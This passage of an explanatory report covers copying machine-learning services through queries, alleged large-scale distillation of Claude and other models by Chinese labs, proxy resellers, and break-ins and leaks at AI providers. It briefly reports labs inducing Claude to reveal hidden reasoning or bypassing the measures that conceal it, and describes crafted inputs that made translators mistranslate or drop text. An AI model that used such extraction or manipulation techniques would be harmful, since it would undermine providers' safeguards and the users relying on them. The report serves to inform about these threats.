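| Microsoft (Bing) | $6,000 | 32.9 | 32.4 | 67.7 |
| Systran | No public price | 27.8 | 27.6 | 69.0 |

Agreement of 65 to 69 can indicate a close copy, because a sentence can have many acceptable translations. Two of the researchers' own models, trained on identical data from different random starting weights, scored 62.1 against each other. That score is only a rough guide, because it came from a different test and from translating German into English. On transcripts of talks, each copy scored within 0.9 points of its original. For Nepali into English, a copy of Google's translator scored 22.0 and the original scored 22.1.

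The costs are estimates at list prices and exclude training. Wallace and colleagues calculated that an attacker could instead collect the translations from a free demonstration page for about $10 of rented computer time. At five seconds a sentence, this would take 6,207 machine-hours, or nearly nine months on one machine, but the attacker could split the work among many machines.

Xu, He and colleagues (2021), in *Student Surpasses Teacher*, trained copies that were better than the services they imitated. They chose subjects that the services were probably not built for, such as financial news, and tested the copies on the same subjects. The sentiment results are percentages of correct answers and the translation results, from German into English, are BLEU scores:

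| Service and task | Queries | Cost | Original | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, sentiment of film reviews | 9,613 | $5 | 84.6% | 88.3% |
| IBM, sentiment of film reviews | 9,613 | Free | 87.3% | 89.2% |
| Google, sentiment of financial text | 1,968 | Free | 68.4% | 83.9% |
| IBM, sentiment of financial text | 1,968 | Free | 58.7% | 85.0% |
| Google, translation of legal text | 2 million | $6,822 | 30.4 | 32.0 |
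| Microsoft (Bing), translation of legal text | 2 million | $3,396 | 34.2 | 35.5 |
| Google, translation of the Koran | 579,000 | $1,211 | 14.3 | 14.6 |
| Microsoft (Bing), translation of the Koran | 579,000 | $590 | 13.2 | 13.7 |

Surprisingly, a copy trained on labels that are wrong two times in five was right 85% of the time. Xu and colleagues attribute the gain to adaptation, because the copy learns only from text on the new subject, while the service was trained for something else. If the service's mistakes are scattered, training can also correct some of them, because the copy learns the pattern behind most of the answers. Training one copy on IBM's and Google's answers together raised its accuracy on financial text to 89.8%.

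Both sentiment services were the companies' own products, so these results are better evidence about IBM than the face-recognition test. But Xu and colleagues used IBM's service as a cheap source of labels. They didn't report how often the copies agreed with the originals, and copies that beat the original by 26 points clearly don't reproduce it.

How much this saves depends on the task. The researchers estimated that people would charge about $98 to label the financial sentences, at five cents each. A similar model trained on human labels got 97.7% right, so somebody who copied both services would have saved $98 and lost eight percentage points of accuracy. People would charge about $1.6 million to translate the legal sentences, compared with $3,396 for Bing.

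### Choosing what to ask

An attacker rarely has the provider's training data. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviews 47 papers on copying image classifiers and sorts the pictures attackers use into four groups: pictures like the original training data, other pictures suited to the same task, unrelated pictures, and artificial pictures made without real data.

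Unrelated pictures are easy to find but can give poor results. In *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey that includes experiments, researchers copied a medical-image classifier by sending it everyday photographs and medical images of another kind. The copies were right only about 35% to 40% of the time. Liang and colleagues point out that commercial services may reject artificial pictures made of random noise. Image generators have made realistic artificial pictures much easier to produce. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025), copies trained on 5,000 generated pictures reached 81.6% accuracy on a standard test with ten kinds of object. An earlier method that also needed no real pictures reached 12.6% with the same number of queries, which is barely better than guessing.

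Attackers can also choose inputs near the decision boundary, where the original model switches from one label to another. A picture that could be either a daisy or a sunflower is much more useful for locating that boundary than an obvious daisy. Yu and colleagues slightly altered ordinary pictures until their current copy classified them wrongly or with low confidence. They sent these pictures to the service, retrained the copy on the answers and repeated the process. Against Google's flower model, 2,550 altered pictures produced a copy with 88.1% accuracy, compared with 60.1% for the same number of randomly chosen pictures.

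Liang and colleagues could not confirm the advantage. With about 2,000 queries to Face++ on one set of faces, altered pictures cut agreement from 68% to 48%, but on the same set, altered pictures raised agreement with Amazon's service from 45% to about 50%. The two teams used different pictures and measures of success. Liang and colleagues also normally trained their copies from scratch, and a copy that hasn't yet learned to interpret faces gives a poor estimate of where the service's boundary lies. On this evidence, an attacker can't count on the technique to work against an unfamiliar service.

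An attacker can also improve the copy using pictures never sent to the service. Jagielski and colleagues used a method called MixMatch, which trains the copy on the service's answers and on the copy's own predicted labels for unsent pictures. With 250 queries, their copy of a house-number classifier reached 95.8% accuracy, while ordinary training with 4,000 queries reached 94.3%. The gain was again smaller on commercial services. Liang and colleagues found that agreement rose by about one percentage point with Microsoft's emotion service and by five or six with Amazon's.

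### Starting from a pretrained model

The thousands of queries in the tables above, very few for networks with millions of weights, were enough because the attackers started with models that were already trained. Anyone can download a model trained on a large public collection to recognise edges, textures and shapes, or to handle ordinary English. Yu and colleagues kept most of such a model fixed and retrained only its last few layers on the service's answers. The copy could already recognise basic visual features, so it only had to learn from the answers how to tell 102 kinds of flower apart.

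Pretraining has the largest effect on copies of text services. Liang and colleagues trained the same language model to imitate Amazon's sentiment service with and without pretraining. Its agreement with the service was 36% without pretraining and 85% with it. For Microsoft's service, the figures were 66% and 86%. Pretraining made only a marginal difference to the copies of emotion services.

Providers also use public pretrained models, so an attacker may have the same starting point. *Examining the Threat Landscape* (2025) reports that companies increasingly prefer to build image classifiers on these models. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), attackers who know which public language model a provider started from can sometimes recover the classification layers the provider added.

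### What a copy is good for

The simplest use of a substitute is to avoid the service's fees, but the savings come late. Wallace and colleagues' 4.5 million sentences contained about 640 million characters. A customer who paid Google's price to translate them would have to translate at least as much again before the copy saved any money, and would also have to pay to train and run it. A copy made for $2 recovers its cost much sooner.

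A competitor could sell the copy, or combine several services into one product for a particular trade, as the work on financial and legal text suggests. Wallace and colleagues mention a real dispute of this sort from 2011, when Google accused Microsoft's Bing of copying its search results through browser toolbars. Microsoft denied it.

An attacker may also use the copy to prepare attacks on the service. With the substitute's weights, he can calculate which small changes to an input will cause a mistake, then try the same input on the service. Wallace and colleagues found that changing "100°F" to "102°F" in an English cry for help made Google's translator give the temperature in German as 22°C. Adding a string of odd words to a sentence made Bing's translator leave out the text after the string in 76 of 100 trials.

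Most such inputs failed on the real services. Of those that changed a chosen word in the copy's translation to its opposite, 22% also worked on Google, 12% on Bing and 23% on Systran. The copies still helped, since inputs prepared on a model that the team had trained on public translations, rather than on a service's output, worked on Google 8.8% of the time, about half as often as those prepared on the copy of Google's translator.

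### How much of the product the copy captures

A copy can perform much worse on material unlike what the attacker trained it on. Liang and colleagues copied Amazon's emotion service using photographs of people who had been told to exaggerate their expressions. The copy agreed with Amazon on 78% of similar photographs but only 34% of more natural ones. A copy of Amazon's sentiment service trained on Yelp reviews agreed with it on 91% of Yelp reviews and 68% of film reviews, while Amazon's own model had to handle both. A copy also stays the same after the last query unless the attacker pays for more answers, while the provider can keep improving the original.

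Some of a substitute's accuracy may not come from the service it copies. Jagielski and colleagues imitated an image classifier with 193 million weights, trained on a billion Instagram pictures. They used it to label 1.3 million public pictures, then trained a substitute on those labels. The substitute's top five choices included the correct label 94.3% of the time, compared with 97.2% for the original. The same network trained on the pictures' public labels reached 93.7%, so using the original's answers closed less than a fifth of the gap between that network and the original.

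The services have changed since the experiments. Microsoft closed its facial-emotion service out of concern that customers might use it to stereotype people or unfairly deny them services. Liang and colleagues had copied that service more closely than Amazon's. IBM still sells text analysis, and Google and Microsoft still run translators, though the models behind them have probably changed since 2020. Liang and colleagues examined stored answers from 2020 to 2022 and found no clear sign that providers had made their services harder to copy. When Microsoft improved its emotion model, the substitute's agreement with the service rose by six points on one set of faces.

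Later laboratory experiments suggest the same. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) tested each of 180 combinations of data, models and query methods against three classifiers and found that a weak original limits how faithful a copy can be. For well-equipped attackers, more accurate models were easier to copy faithfully. This makes sense because correct answers follow a pattern that the copy can also learn from other sources, while mistakes are often peculiar to one model.

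The attacks' rate of improvement is harder to judge. Oliynyk and colleagues found that only a small fraction of the attacks they reviewed could be compared, because researchers gave their attackers different data, models and numbers of queries. An attack that needs 2,000 queries in one paper is therefore not necessarily better than one that needs 20,000 in another. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit the explanations some services give with their answers, does not rank copying methods across papers for the same reason. It recommends plotting a copy's agreement with the original against the number of queries.

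## Large-scale distillation of language models

Wallace and colleagues needed about 4.5 million sentences to copy a single skill, translation, from each service they attacked. A large language model offers hundreds of skills through one interface, and a distiller can choose which to copy. American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of copying skills from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a scale far beyond any laboratory experiment. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges, each consisting of one request and its answer, to a single company over three months.

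### From prompts to a trained model

A distiller chooses a skill to teach its model, such as repairing software, and gathers prompts that call for it. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that getting the prompts is now often the hardest part. He says a collection usually has around a million prompts. A coding prompt may also require a working software environment to test the answer.

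The distiller sends the prompts to the stronger model, the teacher, and stores the responses. It then removes duplicates, tests any code and discards wrong answers. Finally, it trains the student, a model that can already write, on the remaining pairs of prompts and responses. This extra training on selected examples is called supervised fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning raises the probability that the student assigns to each token in the teacher's stored answers. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2, its loss on that token is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. Raising the probability to 0.8 cuts the loss to 0.22. A copy of a sentiment service can learn from all three of the service's scores, but a closed language model usually returns only the token it chose, so the student gets no information about which other tokens were likely. For this reason, Lambert prefers to describe the practice as training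 on synthetic data in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* The method that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named distillation in 2015 trains the student to match all of the teacher's probabilities.

Developers also use a stronger teacher model to clean their training data and to act as a judge in reinforcement learning, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and the training program makes attempts like those that earned high marks more likely. A simple program can mark arithmetic, but marking the conversion of a large piece of software into another programming language takes a very capable judge. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria for use in reinforcement learning. Even with a judge, the student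 must still produce the attempts itself, and Lambert notes that this uses most of the computing.

### Why a reasoning trace is worth more than an answer

*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) includes the problem of how far a man drives in nine years if he drives 37,000 miles every four months. The answer is 999,000 miles. The teacher model's reasoning trace also shows that a year has three four-month periods, so he drives 3 × 37,000 = 111,000 miles a year and 9 × 111,000 = 999,000 miles in nine years. A student model trained only on the final number has to find a method that produces it, and many wrong methods would. Training on the trace corrects the student at every step, and the student can use the same steps on other problems.

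In the team's tests, a student model trained on questions and answers without reasoning solved 3.4% of the problems in GSM8K, a standard collection of school-level math problems. Students trained on reasoning traces from commercial frontier models solved 52% to 55%. The traces helped much less on MATH, a collection of harder competition problems, where they raised the score from 11.3% to between 12% and 16%.

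Providers have responded by hiding the reasoning traces or showing only summaries. This makes the answers less useful for distillation, but some of the loss can be recovered. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) used a separate model to write plausible reasoning for answers from GPT-5.6-Luna, which does not reveal its own. A student trained on the invented reasoning and the answers scored 8.93 percentage points higher on GSM8K than one trained on the answers alone, and 6.40 points higher on a set of 500 MATH problems.

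Other developers have sought the real reasoning traces. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that four of seven accused labs were collecting Claude's hidden reasoning. They either induced the model to include it in the visible answer or bypassed the measures that conceal it. One lab tested more than 12,000 requests. Nearly all failed, but the lab used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

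### The accusations from 2025 to September 2026

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best at an apparently tiny cost. Fortune (2025) reported that within days David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but gave no details. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they believed were connected with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in the autumn of 2024. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI published its evidence.

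In February 2026, Anthropic published the first detailed figures, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax switch nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Google reported a campaign of over 100,000 prompts aimed at reasoning traces, but did not name who was responsible.

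*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote to US lawmakers about Alibaba in June. Anthropic's September report covered seven labs, including Alibaba, and on 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory against six labs.

| Source | Accused | Exchanges (at least) | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek | 150,000 | Not given | |
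| | Moonshot | 3.4 million | Not given | |
| | MiniMax | 13 million | Not given | |
| Anthropic's letter, June 2026 | Alibaba | 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June | 640,000 |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| | Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| | DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
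| | Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| | SenseTime, MiniMax | No total | | |
| NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.ai | "Millions" | Since late 2024 | |

The daily averages are the totals divided by the number of days, and they give a different ranking. Moonshot's total is nearly twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek averaged more than three times as many requests a day as Moonshot during the fortnight that Anthropic measured.

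Anthropic's two figures for Alibaba overlap in May and early June, so they should not be added together. They are also a little hard to reconcile. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges reported in the letter took place after 1 May, Alibaba would have had to send another 122 million between 6 June and the end of July, or 2.2 million a day for eight weeks. That rate is possible, since Anthropic puts the peak at nearly 3 million a day, but Anthropic may also have traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after it wrote the letter.

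Exchanges also do not correspond one-to-one with training examples. A coding assistant may send dozens of requests to finish one task. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean material it had already collected, and Moonshot and DeepSeek used some of theirs only to answer customers.

### Resellers, shared accounts and bought transcripts

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not officially offer their models in China. Proxy resellers, known there as transfer stations, provide access instead. A Chinese customer's program sends its request to the reseller, which forwards it through an account that appears to belong to someone outside China. CNAS found that the best-selling Claude reseller on Chinese shopping platforms had completed over 50,000 transactions. Most of the resellers' customers are not involved in distillation. They include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, according to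 Uren.

The resellers get their accounts through a supply chain. Some businesses register accounts in bulk, and others provide foreign phone numbers or forged identity papers. Agents have travelled to poor countries to recruit people who will pass a provider's identity check in person. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced each one the company banned. CloseAI, a large reseller, lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary expenses.

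Access through these channels can cost 70% to 90% less than the official price. Resellers collect free sign-up credits, misuse educational discounts and split one subscription among several users. Some accounts use stolen cards or keys. Other resellers save money by cheating their customers, as *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes. The CISPA Helmholtz Center, a German research institute, tested resold access to "Gemini-2.5" on medical exam questions. It answered 37% correctly, compared with 83.82% through Google's API. The reseller was probably passing the questions to a weaker model.

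The labs also pool their own accounts. The US agencies say that Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them across teams of developers, which costs less than paying per token. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the advisory singles out StepFun for spreading its traffic across employees' accounts. If a company divides its requests among OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud and Amazon's, each provider sees only part of the pattern. Amazon also promises customers that it won't share their inputs with the companies whose models it hosts.

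A lab can buy transcripts instead of querying the model itself. Resellers see every request and answer that passes through them, and many save and sell the logs. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought such transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. The reseller offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and none of MiniMax's, which Anthropic takes as a sign that its purpose was to collect transcripts. Like resellers' customers, buyers of logs may receive a cheaper model's output labelled "Claude".

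Anthropic alleges that Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi sent their own customers' requests to Claude. It says Moonshot silently forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and returned Claude's answers to people who thought they were using Moonshot's model, Kimi. Moonshot allegedly saved at least some of these exchanges for training. DeepSeek allegedly did the same to selected users of coding tools. Xiaomi allegedly answered its customers with its own model and later replayed their sessions through Claude. Using real customers' requests means a distiller doesn't have to find prompts elsewhere.

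Forwarding also exposes those customers. The material included surveillance footage from a user who Anthropic believes was connected to China's army, and working passwords for a Russian government database. Anthropic doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers, and thinks DeepSeek probably didn't.

### What the answers cost

Lambert guesses that each exchange in Anthropic's February disclosure contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, so the 16 million exchanges would total 160 to 400 billion tokens. Anthropic charged $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.6, its best public model at the time, which would put the total cost between $4 million and $10 million. This is an upper estimate for the assumed lengths, since many of the tokens would have been input, which cost a fifth as much. A reseller's discount of 70% to 90% would lower the range to between $400,000 and $3 million.

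Even $10 million is about 5% of the reported cost of training Google's Gemini Ultra. CNAS estimates that a training run today costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would cost $38 million to $94 million on the same assumptions.

A distiller that buys the answers still has to do a training run, which requires a capable model to start from, computers to fine-tune it and, usually, a long stage of reinforcement learning. It saves on research, human experts and failed experiments, but nobody outside these companies knows how much those would have cost.

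The US agencies say DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training V3, the base model for R1, is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek's technical report said the figure covered only the final run and excluded earlier research and experiments. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February 2026 would have cost less than $100,000 at list price. The agencies' objection therefore depends either on the cost of data taken from other providers, which they did not estimate, or on what the data was worth rather than what DeepSeek paid for it.

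### How strong the evidence is

Nearly all the figures come from companies that compete with the accused. Anthropic also favours export controls on advanced chips, and argued in its February post that distillation strengthens the case for them. It says it traced the accounts through network addresses, payment patterns and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies confirmed parts of this. But Anthropic has not released the records, so outsiders can judge only whether its claims are plausible.

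Some independent evidence supports the general claim. Several Chinese models have identified themselves as Claude, which Lambert attributes to fine-tuning on Claude's text. CNAS quotes a researcher at Fudan University who urged Chinese AI companies to end their reliance on shortcuts. CNAS also argues that campaigns on this scale would be "a remarkable strategic error" if they weren't working. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because a company that spends hundreds of millions on a model could reasonably spend a few million on answers that might not help.

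The advisory should carry more weight than a company's complaint, since intelligence agencies can see things that providers can't. Among the accused companies, StepFun appears only in the advisory, while Xiaomi and SenseTime appear only in Anthropic's report. But the agencies don't seem to have worked entirely independently, since SecureWorld's summary includes MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours, which Anthropic had already published.

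The advisory also contains dates that can't be right as printed. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve came out later, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, dates to the end of March 2025. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released during 2025. But the list also includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which appeared in August and September, after the period the agencies give. Among Moonshot's targets, the agencies list "Nano Banana" and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image separately, although they are the same Google model.

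Another doubtful claim is that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). US export controls had blocked access to Fable 5 until the end of June, and Lambert concludes from the timing that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3. Anthropic's own September report mentions only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models, an attempt on Fable by Zhipu. When US officials made similar accusations about K3 in July, researchers objected that there was no evidence for them (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

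This suggests that the advisory is more reliable about the companies and methods involved than about which model was used to train which, though it doesn't show that the campaigns didn't happen. The agencies say only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of them. SecureWorld points out that the agencies offer this as an inference and present no direct evidence that the state directed the campaigns.

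### Denials and the charge of hypocrisy

China's foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited the country's progress to self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) notes that the ministry did not address the allegations against each company. None of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

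In exchanges with the reviewers of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek denied the earlier suspicion that it had trained R1 on reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that its base model, like most others, had been trained on AI-generated text already on the web. The denial doesn't cover Anthropic's later allegations.

China's commerce ministry, by contrast, called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). Lambert agrees that distillation is common. He says that academics and open-model builders in the United States worried for years about terms that forbid using a model's answers to build competitors, but that no provider acted against the smaller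 ones. CNAS's definition of adversarial distillation covers only developers linked to a foreign adversary, so it would exclude an American company that did the same thing. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the AI companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, instead distinguishes adversarial from "authorized" distillation.

Critics in the West have made a related objection, that AI developers trained their models on copyrighted books and articles without asking, arguing that this was fair use, and now object when others train on their models' output. The comparison is fair as far as training goes, since both sides learn from someone else's text without permission. It doesn't excuse false identities, stolen cards or sending customers' private data to a foreign company without telling them. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* takes roughly this position, defending distillation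 but condemning fraudulent access. Whether the training is unlawful is a separate question.

### How much capability distillation transfers

Early results were discouraging for imitators. In 2023, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned open models on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data from ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70% of the best copy's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But in tests of knowledge and ability, the copies closed little or none of the gap between the original open models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the data covered heavily. They had learned ChatGPT's confident style but not its knowledge. The copies had at most 13 billion weights and were trained on ordinary answers rather than long reasoning traces.

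DeepSeek itself supplied the strongest evidence in the other direction. In 2025 it fine-tuned several open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's reasoning. DeepSeek owned R1 and had its complete reasoning traces, so the conditions were better than an outsider's. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the results. A student with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, where R1 scored 79.8%. The same starting model reached only 47% when DeepSeek trained it by large-scale reinforcement learning without R1. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the student scored 62.1% and R1 scored 71.5%.

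Smaller students lost much more. One with 1.5 billion weights scored 28.9% on AIME and 33.8% on GPQA. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found a similar effect in models that had to complete a teacher's reasoning from partway through. A student with 0.6 billion weights succeeded 71% of the time, while one with 4 billion succeeded 92% of the time. The larger student also gained less from distillation, because it could already solve more of the problems by itself.

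Epoch AI estimates that transferring R1's abilities took only about 4 billion tokens. This complicates Lambert's view that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude were too few to matter, because at his figure of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, they would contain 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens. A well-chosen set of that size could plausibly teach a narrow skill, though hardly the full range of a frontier model. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in July 2026 could teach much more, if DeepSeek kept most of them.

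Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the computing a developer needs severalfold over a broad range of tasks, but not by the factor of ten that separated many Chinese labs from American ones. It calls its evidence patchy. The savings looked much larger on MATH than on GPQA, and some distilled models do well on popular tests but poorly elsewhere. Anthropic reports that its own research produced significant gains in coding and reasoning from fewer exchanges than the labs collected, but it gives no numbers.

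Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less beneficial. Most of a model's gains after basic training used to come from fine-tuning on a teacher's answers, but a growing share now comes from reinforcement learning. The strongest model is often not the best teacher, and teams building open models have struggled to improve their results by switching to it. He still expects distillation to help a lab entering a new field, such as research-level physics, where American models are far ahead.

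Distillation that uses the teacher's probabilities, rather than only its text, has since become more important. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes labs that have a teacher score every token the student writes, whereas reinforcement learning gives one score for the whole attempt. One lab reported better results than with reinforcement learning, using about a tenth of the computing power. A lab has the necessary probabilities for its own models and for open ones, but generally can't get them from Claude or GPT through an API.

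Nobody has measured how much the accused companies gained. According to CNAS, this would require training one of their models twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that no outsider has. The performance gap between models doesn't show how much distillation helped. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Chinese models come closest in science and coding and lag on abstract puzzles. CNAS notes that distillation would produce this pattern, but so would a decision to spend scarce computing power on the skills that customers pay for.

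## Break-ins and accidental exposures at AI providers

Distillers need millions of a model's answers because they don't have its weights. Someone who breaks into the provider could copy the weights directly, along with the code and data used to produce them. In the best-known incidents, though, intruders have mostly stolen source code, passwords and employees' messages.

The companies have confirmed most of these incidents, but often only in part. The account of the 2023 break-in at OpenAI comes from unnamed people who spoke to The New York Times. The figure for Anthropic's leaked code comes from the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms*, a machine-written entry in an AI incident database.

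| Date | Company | Way in | What was taken or exposed | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to June 2023 | Microsoft | A storage link that opened too much | 38 terabytes exposed, including passwords and internal messages | Microsoft |
| February 2022 | Nvidia | Nvidia did not say | Employee passwords and company information, apparently including DLSS code | Nvidia, without naming DLSS |
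| March 2022 | Microsoft | One compromised account | Source code, from Bing and Cortana according to the attackers | Microsoft, without naming products |
| October 2022 | NovelAI | Its code repositories | Source code and image models | NovelAI |
| Early 2023 | OpenAI | Internal messaging systems | Details of AI designs from staff discussions | Unnamed sources |
| November 2023 to early 2024 | Microsoft | A guessed password on an old test account | Emails, then access to some source code | Microsoft |
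| March 2026 | Anthropic | A packaging error | About 500,000 lines of Claude Code's source | OECD entry |
| July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI's models, during a test | Four private code repositories, passwords and keys, private test data | Both companies |
| October 2026 | Anthropic | Another company's business software | Access to salary details, meeting notes and staff chats | Anthropic, in part |

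### Source code from Nvidia and Microsoft

The extortion group Lapsus$ stole files from Nvidia in February 2022 and from Microsoft a month later. According to Microsoft, which tracked the group's attacks on many companies, Lapsus$ bought passwords from criminals and advertised for employees who would sell theirs. Where staff had to approve each login on a phone, the group sent repeated requests in the hope that somebody would accept one. It also phoned help desks to ask for password resets and answered security questions such as the street where the employee had first lived. Once it had an ordinary account, it searched the company's documents, code and chat channels for passwords to accounts with more access.

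Nvidia, which makes the chips that most large models run on, acknowledged that the intruder had taken employee passwords and some proprietary information and was publishing them. Lapsus$ claimed to have a terabyte of data. The files it released included what appeared to be the source code for DLSS, Nvidia software that uses a neural network to sharpen the picture in video games. Nvidia did not mention DLSS in its statement. Unlike a rented model, DLSS ran on customers' own graphics cards, so players already had the trained network in a form that was hard to read, and the leak would have added readable code.

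Lapsus$ claimed to have taken far more from Microsoft than the company confirmed. The group posted a file of over 36 gigabytes and, as The Quint reported, said the file contained about 90% of the code for Bing Maps and around 45% of the code for the search engine Bing and the voice assistant Cortana. Later that day, Microsoft confirmed that the group had compromised a single account with limited access. The company said no customer code or data was involved and did not name any products. Its staff were already investigating the account when Lapsus$ announced the theft, and Microsoft said the announcement led them to step in while the operation was still under way.

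Bing and Cortana both relied on machine learning, but neither Microsoft in its statement nor the group in its boast mentioned trained models. Microsoft also said that it does not rely on keeping its code secret for security, and that seeing the code therefore does not increase the risk. This addresses the worry that stolen code would help someone break in again, but Microsoft did not discuss what a competitor might learn from the code.

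IBM's absence from the table doesn't prove that its AI technology has never been stolen. Reuters reported in December 2018 that hackers working for China's Ministry of State Security had entered IBM's network to reach its clients' computers. The report was about clients' information rather than AI, and IBM said it had no evidence that the hackers had compromised sensitive company data.

### Emails and staff discussions

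Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, broke into Microsoft's email. In late November 2023 it guessed the password of an old test account that had no second login check. It used that account to reach the mailboxes of senior managers and of security and legal staff, and copied messages and attachments. At first it was looking for what Microsoft knew about it. Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024 and disclosed it a week later.

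Microsoft said in January that it had no evidence that the group had accessed source code or AI systems. In March it reported that the group had used information from the stolen emails to enter some source-code repositories and internal systems. The January statement may have been true at the time, since the group seems to have used the information afterwards. Microsoft did not say in March which repositories the group had entered or whether any held AI code.

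The New York Times reported in July 2024 that an intruder had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details of its AI designs from an online forum where employees discussed their work. According to the newspaper's sources, the intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the intruder had taken no customer information and was probably a private individual without ties to a foreign government.

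Staff discussions can be worth stealing even if they contain no code, because an engineer may be able to describe a valuable training method in a few paragraphs. Outsiders don't know how much detail the OpenAI forum contained, so they can't tell whether the intruder learned anything a competitor could have used.

### Files published by mistake

Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of private data. In 2020 they posted a link on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so that others could download their image-recognition models. The link gave access to the entire storage account instead of the one folder they meant to share. The account also held backups of two employees' computers, which contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages.

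The security company Wiz found the link in June 2023 and told Microsoft, which disabled it within two days. The link had been public for almost three years, and Microsoft's researchers had extended its expiry date to 2051. It also allowed anyone to change or delete the files, so an attacker could have planted malicious code in models that others were downloading. Microsoft said that no customer data had been exposed. Wiz warned that owners have great difficulty tracking such links, which limits what anyone can know about who else used this one.

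In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally included about 500,000 lines of Claude Code's source code in a release of the program, which runs on a programmer's computer and sends requests to Claude. According to the OECD entry, the release revealed proprietary technology and internal plans. It did not include the model's weights, because the model runs on remote servers. A competitor could still study how Anthropic instructs the model, connects it to other programs and handles long tasks. Much of what customers value in a coding assistant depends on that software.

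### Cathedral and Anthropic's business systems

Abdullahi (2026) reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that in October 2026, AI agents run by the security startup Cathedral took under 12 hours to enter Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws. Former members of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, founded the startup, which sells AI security tools to the US government and companies.

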